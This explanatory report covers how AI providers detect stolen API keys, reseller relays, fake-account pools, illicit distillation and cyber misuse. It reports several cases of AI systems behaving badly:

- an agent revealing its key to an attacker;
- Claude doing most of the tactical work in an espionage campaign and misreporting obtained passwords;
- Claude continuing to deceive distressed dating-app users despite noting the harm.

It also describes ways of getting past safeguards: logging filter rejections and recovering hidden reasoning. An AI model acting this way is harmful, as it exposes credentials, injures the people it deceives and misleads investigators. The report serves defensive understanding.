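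The records showed that the agents searched the internet for gateways, extracted and tested the keys stored in them, and added the working keys to a pool, which powered the search for more keys. The agents graded each find as level 1 if it was only a lead, level 2 if it was a key that had made a successful call, and level 3 if it had a measurable payoff, such as a balance to spend. They placed little value on keys that had been public for more than 30 days.

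Presumably the thieves expected others to have drained such keys, or their owners to have replaced them. Many old keys do still work, however.

### Working keys that stay public for a year

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched archived pages from about 10 million popular websites, dated September 2025, for keys. It found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI. Some of the keys belonged to major banks and public-safety systems. Anthropic was not among the 14 services.

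To find out how long the keys had been public, the researchers searched copies of the same pages from up to five years earlier for the first 15 characters of each key. The keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months. Demir and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone had abused them, so the result doesn't contradict the Stony Brook experiment. A key can also stay public for a year without attracting thieves if their bots mostly search places that list new material, such as Docker Hub.

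Developers often miss these keys because they check the wrong files. About 84% of the keys were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to a visitor's browser. Most of those were in bundles that software assembles when the developer publishes the site, so the key may not appear in the source code at all. Another 16% of the JavaScript cases came from code the site loaded from another company.

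The search also shows that a distinctive format makes keys easier to find, both for honest scanners and for thieves. The researchers looked for text with the right format, then tested each candidate with the service. GitHub's keys look like many other 40-character strings, and only 119 of 1.9 million candidates worked. Telegram's keys have an unusual structure, and 186 of 219 worked. For OpenAI, 181 of 1,037 worked. The others had the right format, but their owners or OpenAI had already revoked or replaced most of them.

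Other searches have found far more working credentials, though for many kinds of service, not just AI. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than half a million in public code on that site. *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a search of 7.25 million projects on Gitee, a Chinese equivalent of GitHub, that found OpenAI and DeepSeek keys. Constantin reports that the search behind the 768 AWS keys mentioned earlier tested 10,616 in all, and that 88% still worked.

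### How a leaked key gets disabled

Secret scanning is the automatic search for keys in places where they shouldn't be. GitHub and its competitors GitLab and Bitbucket scan the code that developers upload. On GitHub, the process for an AWS key works roughly as follows, according to The CyberWire:

1. GitHub's scanner finds text that looks like an AWS key.
2. GitHub sends it to AWS.
3. AWS tests whether the key is real.
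4. If it is, AWS emails the owner, with a subject line saying that action is required.

This is much more precise than looking for theft in usage data. Once the company that issued a key has tested it, the company knows for certain that the key is real and public. It doesn't yet know whether anyone has abused the key, but it can replace the key without knowing.

Companies differ in what they do next. Demir and colleagues write that Google Cloud and Azure automatically disable leaked keys, notify the owners, or both. AWS also puts leaked keys under a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions, but Constantin points out that it still allows many damaging ones. An owner who assumes that AWS has dealt with the problem may leave a key in use that still works for an attacker.

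Suppose a developer at the shop with the chatbot accidentally publishes its key at 2 a.m. If the provider disables the key, the chatbot stops working within minutes, and the shop loses any business it would have done overnight. If the provider only sends an email, nobody reads it until 9 a.m., and by then a thief could spend $13,440 at Brucato's ceiling of $1,920 an hour. For most customers, a night without a chatbot would do less harm than the theft, but this may not be true for a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages. A provider could therefore let customers choose in advance whether it disables leaked keys or only emails them.

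Notifying people about leaked keys works slowly on its own. Demir and colleagues emailed 9,746 addresses at 2,435 organisations and businesses, and followed up after a week. After two weeks, about half of the exposed keys were gone. Techzine reports that about 25% of developers who had leaked a secret in a container removed it within one or two days.

Removing a key from a page or an image doesn't revoke it. Any bot that has already copied the key can keep using it until the owner or provider disables it. Owners can easily overlook this because they can't see the copies. A provider's notice should ask the owner to replace the key first and then remove the exposed one from the page or image.

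GitHub also tries to prevent leaks with push protection, which blocks an upload when it detects a secret and is now on by default. Even so, about 200,000 of the working credentials that Arghire describes became public after GitHub made it the default. Push protection can't detect every format, and many leaks never pass through GitHub.

### Leaks that no scanner can see

Secret scanners can find leaked keys only if they are posted publicly. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, may have exposed the AI keys of 1.4% of users. Those users received notices about revoking their keys. The keys worked as usual and appeared on no public page, so their owners and the AI providers depended on OpenCode to warn them.

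A company that stores its customers' keys can put a few decoys among them to help detect break-ins. No researcher has any reason to test a key from a private database, so a single call using a decoy would be strong evidence of a break-in. The same decoy on GitHub might produce dozens of alerts, many of them triggered by companies looking for leaks.

A provider could also plant its own decoy keys in public places and record which network addresses test them. If one of those addresses tests a customer's key a minute later, that key has probably leaked too. This would miss many thieves, because they use many addresses. In the experiment by Elzer and colleagues, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoy servers, and 8% contacted all four. The provider would also have to distinguish thieves from researchers, who can use the same tools. Demir and colleagues found AWS keys with TruffleHog,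 a free scanner, and checked them with the same identity call that thieves use. Anthropic describes a criminal who used TruffleHog to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets.

### How METR missed $600,000 of stolen usage

The best-documented theft of an AI key happened to METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. METR (2026) describes how it lost the key in March 2026 and why it took so long to notice.

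A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google sign-in. But the software, much of it written by an AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the sign-in, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

The attacker then asked an agent on the server for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also set up a way to get back into the server, and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, or roughly $28,600 a day, but the models' developer had given METR free credits.

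METR gives three reasons why nobody raised the alarm. First, its own experiments often use enormous numbers of tokens and produce many strange errors, including false messages that METR has exceeded its limits. Staff had learned to ignore signs that would have alarmed most customers. Second, not all staff could see, on the internal usage dashboard, the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. Third, METR wasn't paying, so it received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on a key like this one.

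METR's usual spending varied so much that even $28,600 a day didn't stand out. A more sensitive alarm would probably have made the problem worse, because staff were already getting too many meaningless alerts. After the incident, METR worked to eliminate those alerts and added spending alerts where it could.

METR eventually realised that a large increase in usage wasn't part of any evaluation. It traced the theft to the researcher's server, replaced the credentials there, and informed the AI company. It doesn't say whether the company had already noticed.

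METR might have discovered the theft much earlier by comparing each day's usage with the experiments scheduled for that day. The thief's share would have matched no scheduled experiment, even if the total looked normal. Only the customer can make this comparison, unless it shares its plans with the provider. The provider could have looked for requests from new addresses, but this might have failed because the attacker had continuing access to the server and could have sent the requests from there.

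### What other victims lost

A theft of the same size can be obvious on another customer's account. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose Google key was allegedly compromised in February 2026. They normally spent $180 a month, or about $6 a day, but were charged about $82,000 in two days. That is nearly 7,000 times their usual rate, a jump large enough to spot without statistics. The developers reportedly asked Google to reduce the bill and said it hadn't offered to.

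Victims in the report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant often lost more, with bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Muncaster's headline put some businesses' losses at up to $1 million. In the Unit 42 case that Smith cites, the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped the theft.

In Anthropic's case, where criminals used a key for roughly three weeks, the token cost may have been the smallest part of the damage. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, had taken AI keys from companies that supplied the victim's business software. They used one key to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service, and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. The key's owner could have followed every rule for protecting it and still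 lost it through a supplier.

The table compares these cases. Where it has a dash or "not stated", the provider may still have noticed first.

| Case | How access was lost | How long abuse ran | Who noticed, and from what | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | An AI agent on an open server revealed the key | About three weeks | METR, from usage that no evaluation explained | About $600,000 in free credits |
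| Key in Anthropic's report | Theft from a software supplier | About three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Developers in Mexico | Compromised key | About two days | – | About $82,000 |
| Victims in Google's report | Compromised cloud resources | Under eight hours for one burst of 500,000 calls | – | Over $100,000 a day for some, up to $1 million in total |

METR's is the only case in the table where it is clear who raised the alarm. In the 2024 theft of Microsoft customers' keys, by contrast, Microsoft discovered the abuse. Sometimes the first warning comes from a third party. In May 2026, METR learned from a tip that financially motivated hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to advanced models.

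Public cases probably make providers look worse at detection than they are. A customer with an $82,000 bill has more reason to complain in public than one whose provider disabled a stolen key after ten minutes. Providers could correct this by publishing, for all the stolen keys they disable, how often they noticed the theft before the owner did and how much the thief had spent by then.

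## How can a provider recognise resold access and pools of fake accounts?

Providers keep records, set limits, calculate baselines and issue bans by account, which works well as long as each account belongs to a different user. Reselling breaks this assumption, because dozens of strangers may share one account, or one operator may control thousands of accounts.

### How a reseller relay works

A reseller relay passes many buyers' requests through keys or accounts that it controls. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and Chinese labs generally reach it through relays, which are also known as transfer stations. A typical relay works like this:

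1. The operator builds an account pool, a set of accounts that one operator runs and uses interchangeably. According to Anthropic, relays open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and add API keys stolen from real customers.
2. A buyer pays the operator and gets a key that works only with the relay.
3. The buyer's software sends a request to the relay. The relay replaces the buyer's key with one from the pool and forwards the request, often through a server in a country that the provider serves.
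4. The provider charges the pool account and answers. The relay passes the answer on, and may keep a copy to sell.
5. When the provider bans an account, the relay switches to another.

The provider deals only with the relay, so it never receives the buyer's name, card or network address. In February 2026, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed requests from labs harvesting Claude's answers with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that host Claude, so no single company sees all of it.

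Suppose a relay has 200 accounts and 1,000 buyers, and sends each request to an account picked at random. If a buyer splits a harmful task into five requests, the chance that all five reach the same account is (1/200)⁴, or one in 1.6 billion. A monitor that tracks each account's history would see pieces of hundreds of people's work in every account, and almost never a complete task. It might also combine mildly suspicious requests from several unrelated buyers and wrongly flag them as one person's plan.

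### Many people behind one account

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes an account that produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer produced the grant application with Claude in about an hour. Anyone who assumed all the messages came from one person would have badly misjudged what that customer was doing.

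The account had other suspicious features that a provider can check without reading any prompts. Someone had created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and its traffic came through US servers that hid its origin. The operator also logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had used.

A provider that can read the prompts can also check how varied they are. A shop's chatbot also serves many strangers through one account, but its requests share a system prompt and are nearly all about the shop's products. Requests from a relay that resells access may have little in common except the API key. They may come in a dozen languages and from different kinds of software, with many unrelated conversations running at once.

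Legitimate gateways mix many users' traffic just as illicit relays do. A provider can recognise the gateways it has contracts with and could require them to attach an anonymous ID for each user, so that it could again monitor each user separately. An illicit relay could also attach IDs, but it could make them up.

Banning a shared account cuts off everyone who uses it, including people who may not know the access is illicit, but it may not stop the operator for long. Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to several companies' models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator was back within days. The researchers also continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store a customer's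 prompts and answers.

### Linking accounts in a graph

To find one operator behind many accounts, a provider can draw a graph in which each account is a point, called a node, and a line, called an edge, joins any two accounts that have something in common. This might be a payment card, a pattern in their email addresses, a network address, the timing of their requests or a repeated passage in their prompts. Accounts connected by a chain of edges form a group.

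The table shows six invented accounts. The numbers are only labels. For example, A and B used cards from the same issuer but sent requests from different addresses.

| Account | Card issuer | Email pattern | Network address | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Sharing one feature proves very little, since thousands of people have cards from the same issuer. So the provider links two accounts only if they share at least two features. A and B share an issuer and an email pattern; B and C share an email pattern and an address; C and D share an issuer and a template; D and E share an email pattern and an address; and E and F share an issuer and a template. These five links join all six accounts into one group, although A and F share no features.

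However, the six customers are connected in a chain, so one false link would split the group. If C and D match by coincidence, the provider has two separate groups of three. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being genuine, the chance that all five are genuine is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That would justify an investigation, but it is a poor basis for banning six customers.

Coincidences become a bigger problem as the number of accounts grows. Suppose that one in 50 pairs of unrelated accounts share a card issuer and one in 100 share an email pattern. If the two are independent, one pair in 5,000 will share both. Among 1,000 accounts there are 499,500 pairs, so this combination would produce about 100 false edges. Among 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, so it would produce about a million false edges, an average of 20 per account. Other combinations would add more, and nearly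 all the provider's customers would end up in one group.

A provider can avoid this by starting with a small set, such as accounts opened in the same week as several banned ones. It can also give more weight to rarer features, commonly by scoring each shared feature as −log₁₀(p), where p is the share of unrelated pairs that have it in common. The issuer then scores 1.7 and the email pattern 2, for a total of 3.7. A long prompt template shared by only one unrelated pair in a million would score 6 by itself. If the provider required a score of 6 for an edge, such templates would produce about 5,000 false edges among 100,000 accounts, or one for every 20 accounts.

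### Offices and legitimate resellers

A graph can show that accounts belong together, but the provider needs other evidence that their owner is doing something wrong. Forty employees of one company may share a payment card, an email domain, an office network and a set of prompt templates. Their accounts would be much more tightly linked than accounts A to F, even though all the employees were innocent.

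A legitimate reseller can also make unrelated customers look connected. Suppose a reseller pays for 300 small businesses' accounts with one card and sends all their traffic through one server. All 300 accounts then share a card and an IP address, so the provider's two-feature rule groups them together. If the operator of the six accounts opens account F through the same reseller, the rule adds the 300 businesses to the suspicious group. Banning that group would cut off 300 honest customers along with the six accounts.

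The provider can prevent this by ignoring known resellers' cards and addresses, and by giving less weight to any feature that very many accounts share. It can also check whether a group depends on a single edge or account. Account F is the only connection between the other five accounts and the 300 businesses, which suggests that the provider has merged two groups that don't belong together.

Operators also try to remove the links between their accounts. The first of two pools that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. Each account could then have its own card number and appear to connect from a different home. The accounts' activity is harder to disguise. In the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated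 timing, and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, which spreads work across accounts so that none does too much.

### The campaigns that Anthropic measured in 2026

The largest known pools served illicit distillation, which means covertly harvesting a model's answers at scale to train another model without permission. Distillation itself is a standard technique, and labs often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's February disclosure covered three labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges between them. The September report covers seven. For five of them it gives a total:

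| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak; nearly 5,000 in the first pool |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
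| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Volume per account varied widely across these campaigns. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. In ten days, Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges through a system for cleaning up Claude's reasoning, an average of about 280 a day for each of the 273 accounts. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts handled almost 300,000 requests in ten days, fewer than six a day each. Many individual customers use Claude more than that, so no sensible limit on volume per account would have caught Moonshot's accounts.

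Moonshot's requests would also have looked ordinary because they came from real people doing real work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to extract Claude's reasoning for training. It accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests from users of certain coding tools in a similar way.

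Two other labs used methods that a search for account pools may miss. SenseTime's training data included exchanges with Claude that it had bought from outside vendors, which had collected them from users of applications and routing services. A lab that buys data this way may never send the provider a suspicious request. MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no obvious connection to the lab. The relay sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to harvest the exchanges.

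The published totals depend heavily on which traffic a provider attributes to whom. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to two US senators, put the Alibaba campaign at about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. The later total of 151 million for May to July is more than 1.6 million a day. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more of it to Alibaba by September. The account numbers are even harder to compare, since the September report doesn't give the size of the second pool.

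### Why Anthropic identifies the organisation first

Anthropic says it tries to attribute relay accounts to a specific organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts individually. Suppose a relay has 5,000 accounts, the provider bans 100 a day, and the operator opens 100 a day to replace them. The pool never shrinks, and every ban helps the operator learn which accounts the provider can detect. If the provider instead quietly maps the pool for two weeks and then bans 4,500 accounts at once, the operator needs 45 days to rebuild at the same rate.

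The harvesting continues while the provider waits, and two weeks at the Alibaba campaign's peak rate would come to about 42 million exchanges. The strategy also fails if the operator can move to accounts the provider hasn't found, as happened after Anthropic banned the first Alibaba pool.

Accounts that suddenly become busy within hours of a mass ban, and send the same fixed prompt as the banned accounts, very probably belong to the same operator. To make them easier to spot, a provider could record which accounts are nearly idle just before the ban.

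A graph can show that 5,000 accounts have the same operator, but not who the operator is. To identify operators in February, Anthropic used evidence including network addresses, request metadata, and reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says that metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans. Anthropic did not release the underlying metadata, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions.

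Relays make it harder to tell who sent a request because one pool of accounts can serve several labs. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a provider attributed all of a pool's traffic to the pool's biggest customer, it would overstate that customer's share and miss the others.

### What extraction classifiers add

Payment and network data can reveal a relay, but they don't distinguish requests that harvest model outputs from ordinary ones, such as a student asking for help with an essay. Anthropic has therefore trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities. In February it said these could detect prompts that try to get Claude to write out its reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data.

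Many harvesting prompts look harmless one at a time. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. This becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A classifier that judged only the text couldn't catch these prompts without also flagging every data analyst who wrote a similar one. The text is much stronger evidence when combined with the links between accounts.

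When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It strengthened the classifiers it uses for this around the launch of Fable 5, but gives no recall or false-positive rate for them. Innocent groups can also look like a campaign, as the teams running a maths test did in Khilar's experiment.

Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full. Some labs got around this by saving the reference code that stands for the hidden reasoning, starting a new session and getting Claude to turn the code back into text. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't change the parts of a conversation that led up to a piece of reasoning, which blocks another common workaround. These measures work even on pools of fake accounts that the provider hasn't found. Accounts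 with signs of resale may also have to pass an identity check.

### What other companies, governments and the accused say

Other companies besides Anthropic have reported such campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for large-scale distillation of its models. According to Just Security, Google's Threat Intelligence Group documented similar attempts against Gemini and said they had increased over the previous year. As early as 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

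ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes an April 2026 White House memo that accused groups based mainly in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" along with jailbreaks meant to expose proprietary information. Harvesting can therefore involve both kinds of abuse that providers monitor.

On September 8, two days before Anthropic's report came out, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese AI firms in an advisory. The firms were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberInsider reports that the targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI,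 Google and xAI, and that the agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Five companies appear on both lists. Only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The differences could mean that different labs targeted different providers. It's unclear how far the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's account, since Anthropic was already sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

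China has rejected the accusations. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", and TechRadar quotes an earlier denial that stressed China's respect for intellectual property. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter for the state-run Global Times, when Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment. The article quotes Tian Feng, who said distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

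These replies address whether distillation is legitimate and what motivates the accusers, but they don't explain the fake accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. For a provider's monitoring team, the answer is fairly simple, because opening thousands of accounts with stolen cards and false names is fraud whatever the operator does with the answers. Whether customers who paid honestly should be allowed to train on a model's answers is a harder question, which detection methods can't settle.

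### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The clearest public account of a relay comes from Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, the group that sold stolen access to AI services and ways to bypass their safeguards. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two pieces of software. A program called de3u let users request images from OpenAI's DALL-E model through a simple form, without writing code. A relay forwarded their requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service using API keys stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

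The stolen keys and the jailbreaking tools made each other more useful. De3u tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and it showed users when the filter had rejected a prompt. The relay also recorded the filter's decisions, which Microsoft alleges helped the group work out how to get past the safeguards. The operator of a relay with many users can learn something from every rejected prompt that helps the next buyer, while violations accumulate on the accounts of the companies whose keys were stolen.

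When Microsoft confirms enough abuse on an Azure account, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. If a relay is using a stolen key, that email goes to the victim and may be their first sign of the theft, but it doesn't stop the relay.

The group made thousands of harmful images, according to Microsoft. But three of the seven unnamed users in the complaint apparently used stolen access without making anything that broke the content rules. Content checks would not have found them, so a provider that wants to stop all of a relay's users has to find the relay or the stolen keys.

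Microsoft filed the suit in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members began blaming one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers tips about fellow members. An anonymous emailer said a single relay had more than 3,500 users, which Microsoft hasn't confirmed.

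In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the seizure cut off the group's revenue and damaged its ability to misuse AI. The same page reports arrests in one other Microsoft case and prison sentences in another, but neither for Storm-2139. The software may also have outlasted the website, because according to the complaint, three of the four people Microsoft named had their own versions of the relay. One was adapted for Google's cloud and two for several companies' AI services.

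## What do providers report about the misuse they catch?

Few cases end in a lawsuit like Microsoft's. Most of what outsiders know about misuse comes from threat reports, in which providers describe operations they found and shut down. The providers choose which cases to include, and outsiders can rarely check the evidence.

### From the first signal to the published report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out the usual steps in a case:

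1. Investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, Anthropic's enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, or public sources.
2. They review the activity to find out what the person was doing and how.
3. If the evidence allows, they work out who was behind it.
4. They ban the accounts.
5. Anthropic uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and products.
6. Where relevant, it shares them with governments, partners and the public.

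Partners and public sources matter because a provider usually sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abuse is seldom limited to one platform. A scammer may write messages with ChatGPT but send them on WhatsApp, so OpenAI sees the drafts while WhatsApp sees who was targeted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Its members ran fake dating profiles, posed as police officers collecting fines, and generated images of forged passports.

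Public research can also link an account to a known group. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A match like that is useful even if the account's prompts are ambiguous.

Social media companies can detect a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says it may see the campaign earlier, while someone is still building it.

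### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers matched the actions in a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account.

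Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) developed malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already broken into.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these components instead of multiplying them. With multiplication, someone who had used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim would score zero.

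The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high score. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27). The group behind the espionage campaign described below scored 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, so a monitor that only counted techniques would not have singled it out.

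Anthropic responded by expanding its classifiers and activation probes to catch the techniques that high-scoring accounts tended to use. It is also developing signals to detect AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack without human direction. It now immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as requests to develop ransomware. Security professionals who need help with tasks that attackers also perform can apply to a verification programme.

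Better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and it could produce a rise that large even if attackers became no more dangerous. Suppose 900 low-risk and 450 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, or 180 and 90, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 180 low-risk attackers but catches half of the higher-risk ones, or 225, so the higher-risk share of banned accounts rises to 56%.

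The scores also draw partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so an updated classifier might raise them. The kinds of action recorded are better evidence of a real change because they don't depend on the score. Between the two halves, searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits the researchers' view that attackers are using AI more once they have broken in.

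Both results come from the same 832 accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that these are only the banned accounts with enough detail to study. An account banned after one bad request might leave too little to analyse, and attackers Anthropic never caught are missing. The study therefore can't show how common cyber misuse is or what share of it Anthropic detects.

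### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

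The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, then writing and testing an exploit for it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

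Anthropic says the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company doesn't say which tool detected it, how many accounts the group used, or when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

Some of the evidence would have been visible in usage metadata. At the peak of the attack, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and sent Claude far more data than it got back as text. Anthropic cites these patterns as proof that software was running the attack, but doesn't say whether they helped to reveal it. A company that summarises thousands of documents a day would produce the same patterns.

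Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Each day of waiting could have meant another break-in, whereas with a pool of fake accounts it can make sense to wait and ban them all together. Transcripts can mislead investigators about the damage, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started developing techniques for investigating large operations spread over many sessions or accounts.

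### Dating apps that looked like companion apps

In the second case, even reading all the conversations together might not have revealed the harm. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for their fake users. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages.

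That is about 500 messages per persona, or 36 a day, which is unremarkable for a chatbot. Users paid for more messages with coins they bought in the app. The studio also hired real people, who accounted for about a quarter of the profiles and handled tasks Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. Another company's AI model suggested replies for these workers to send.

The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. No single exchange showed that the person on the other end was paying and had been told that every user was human. To discover the fraud, someone had to compare the prompt with the studio's advertising for its apps.

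Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some with people who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, its reasoning mentioned the harm, but it still wrote the reply. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could have treated those remarks as a warning.

Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed the studio. The studio got its access through Chinese resellers, and Anthropic says it often catches accounts linked to such networks through its broader checks for account abuse. A search for fake accounts may have found an operation that content monitoring had missed. Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

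### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft disclose

OpenAI's reports describe operators' behaviour in considerable detail but give much less information about how OpenAI found them. For example, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The evidence included prompts in Simplified Chinese, connections through virtual private networks, internal work reports and matching posts on X. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts or say how long they were active before it banned them.

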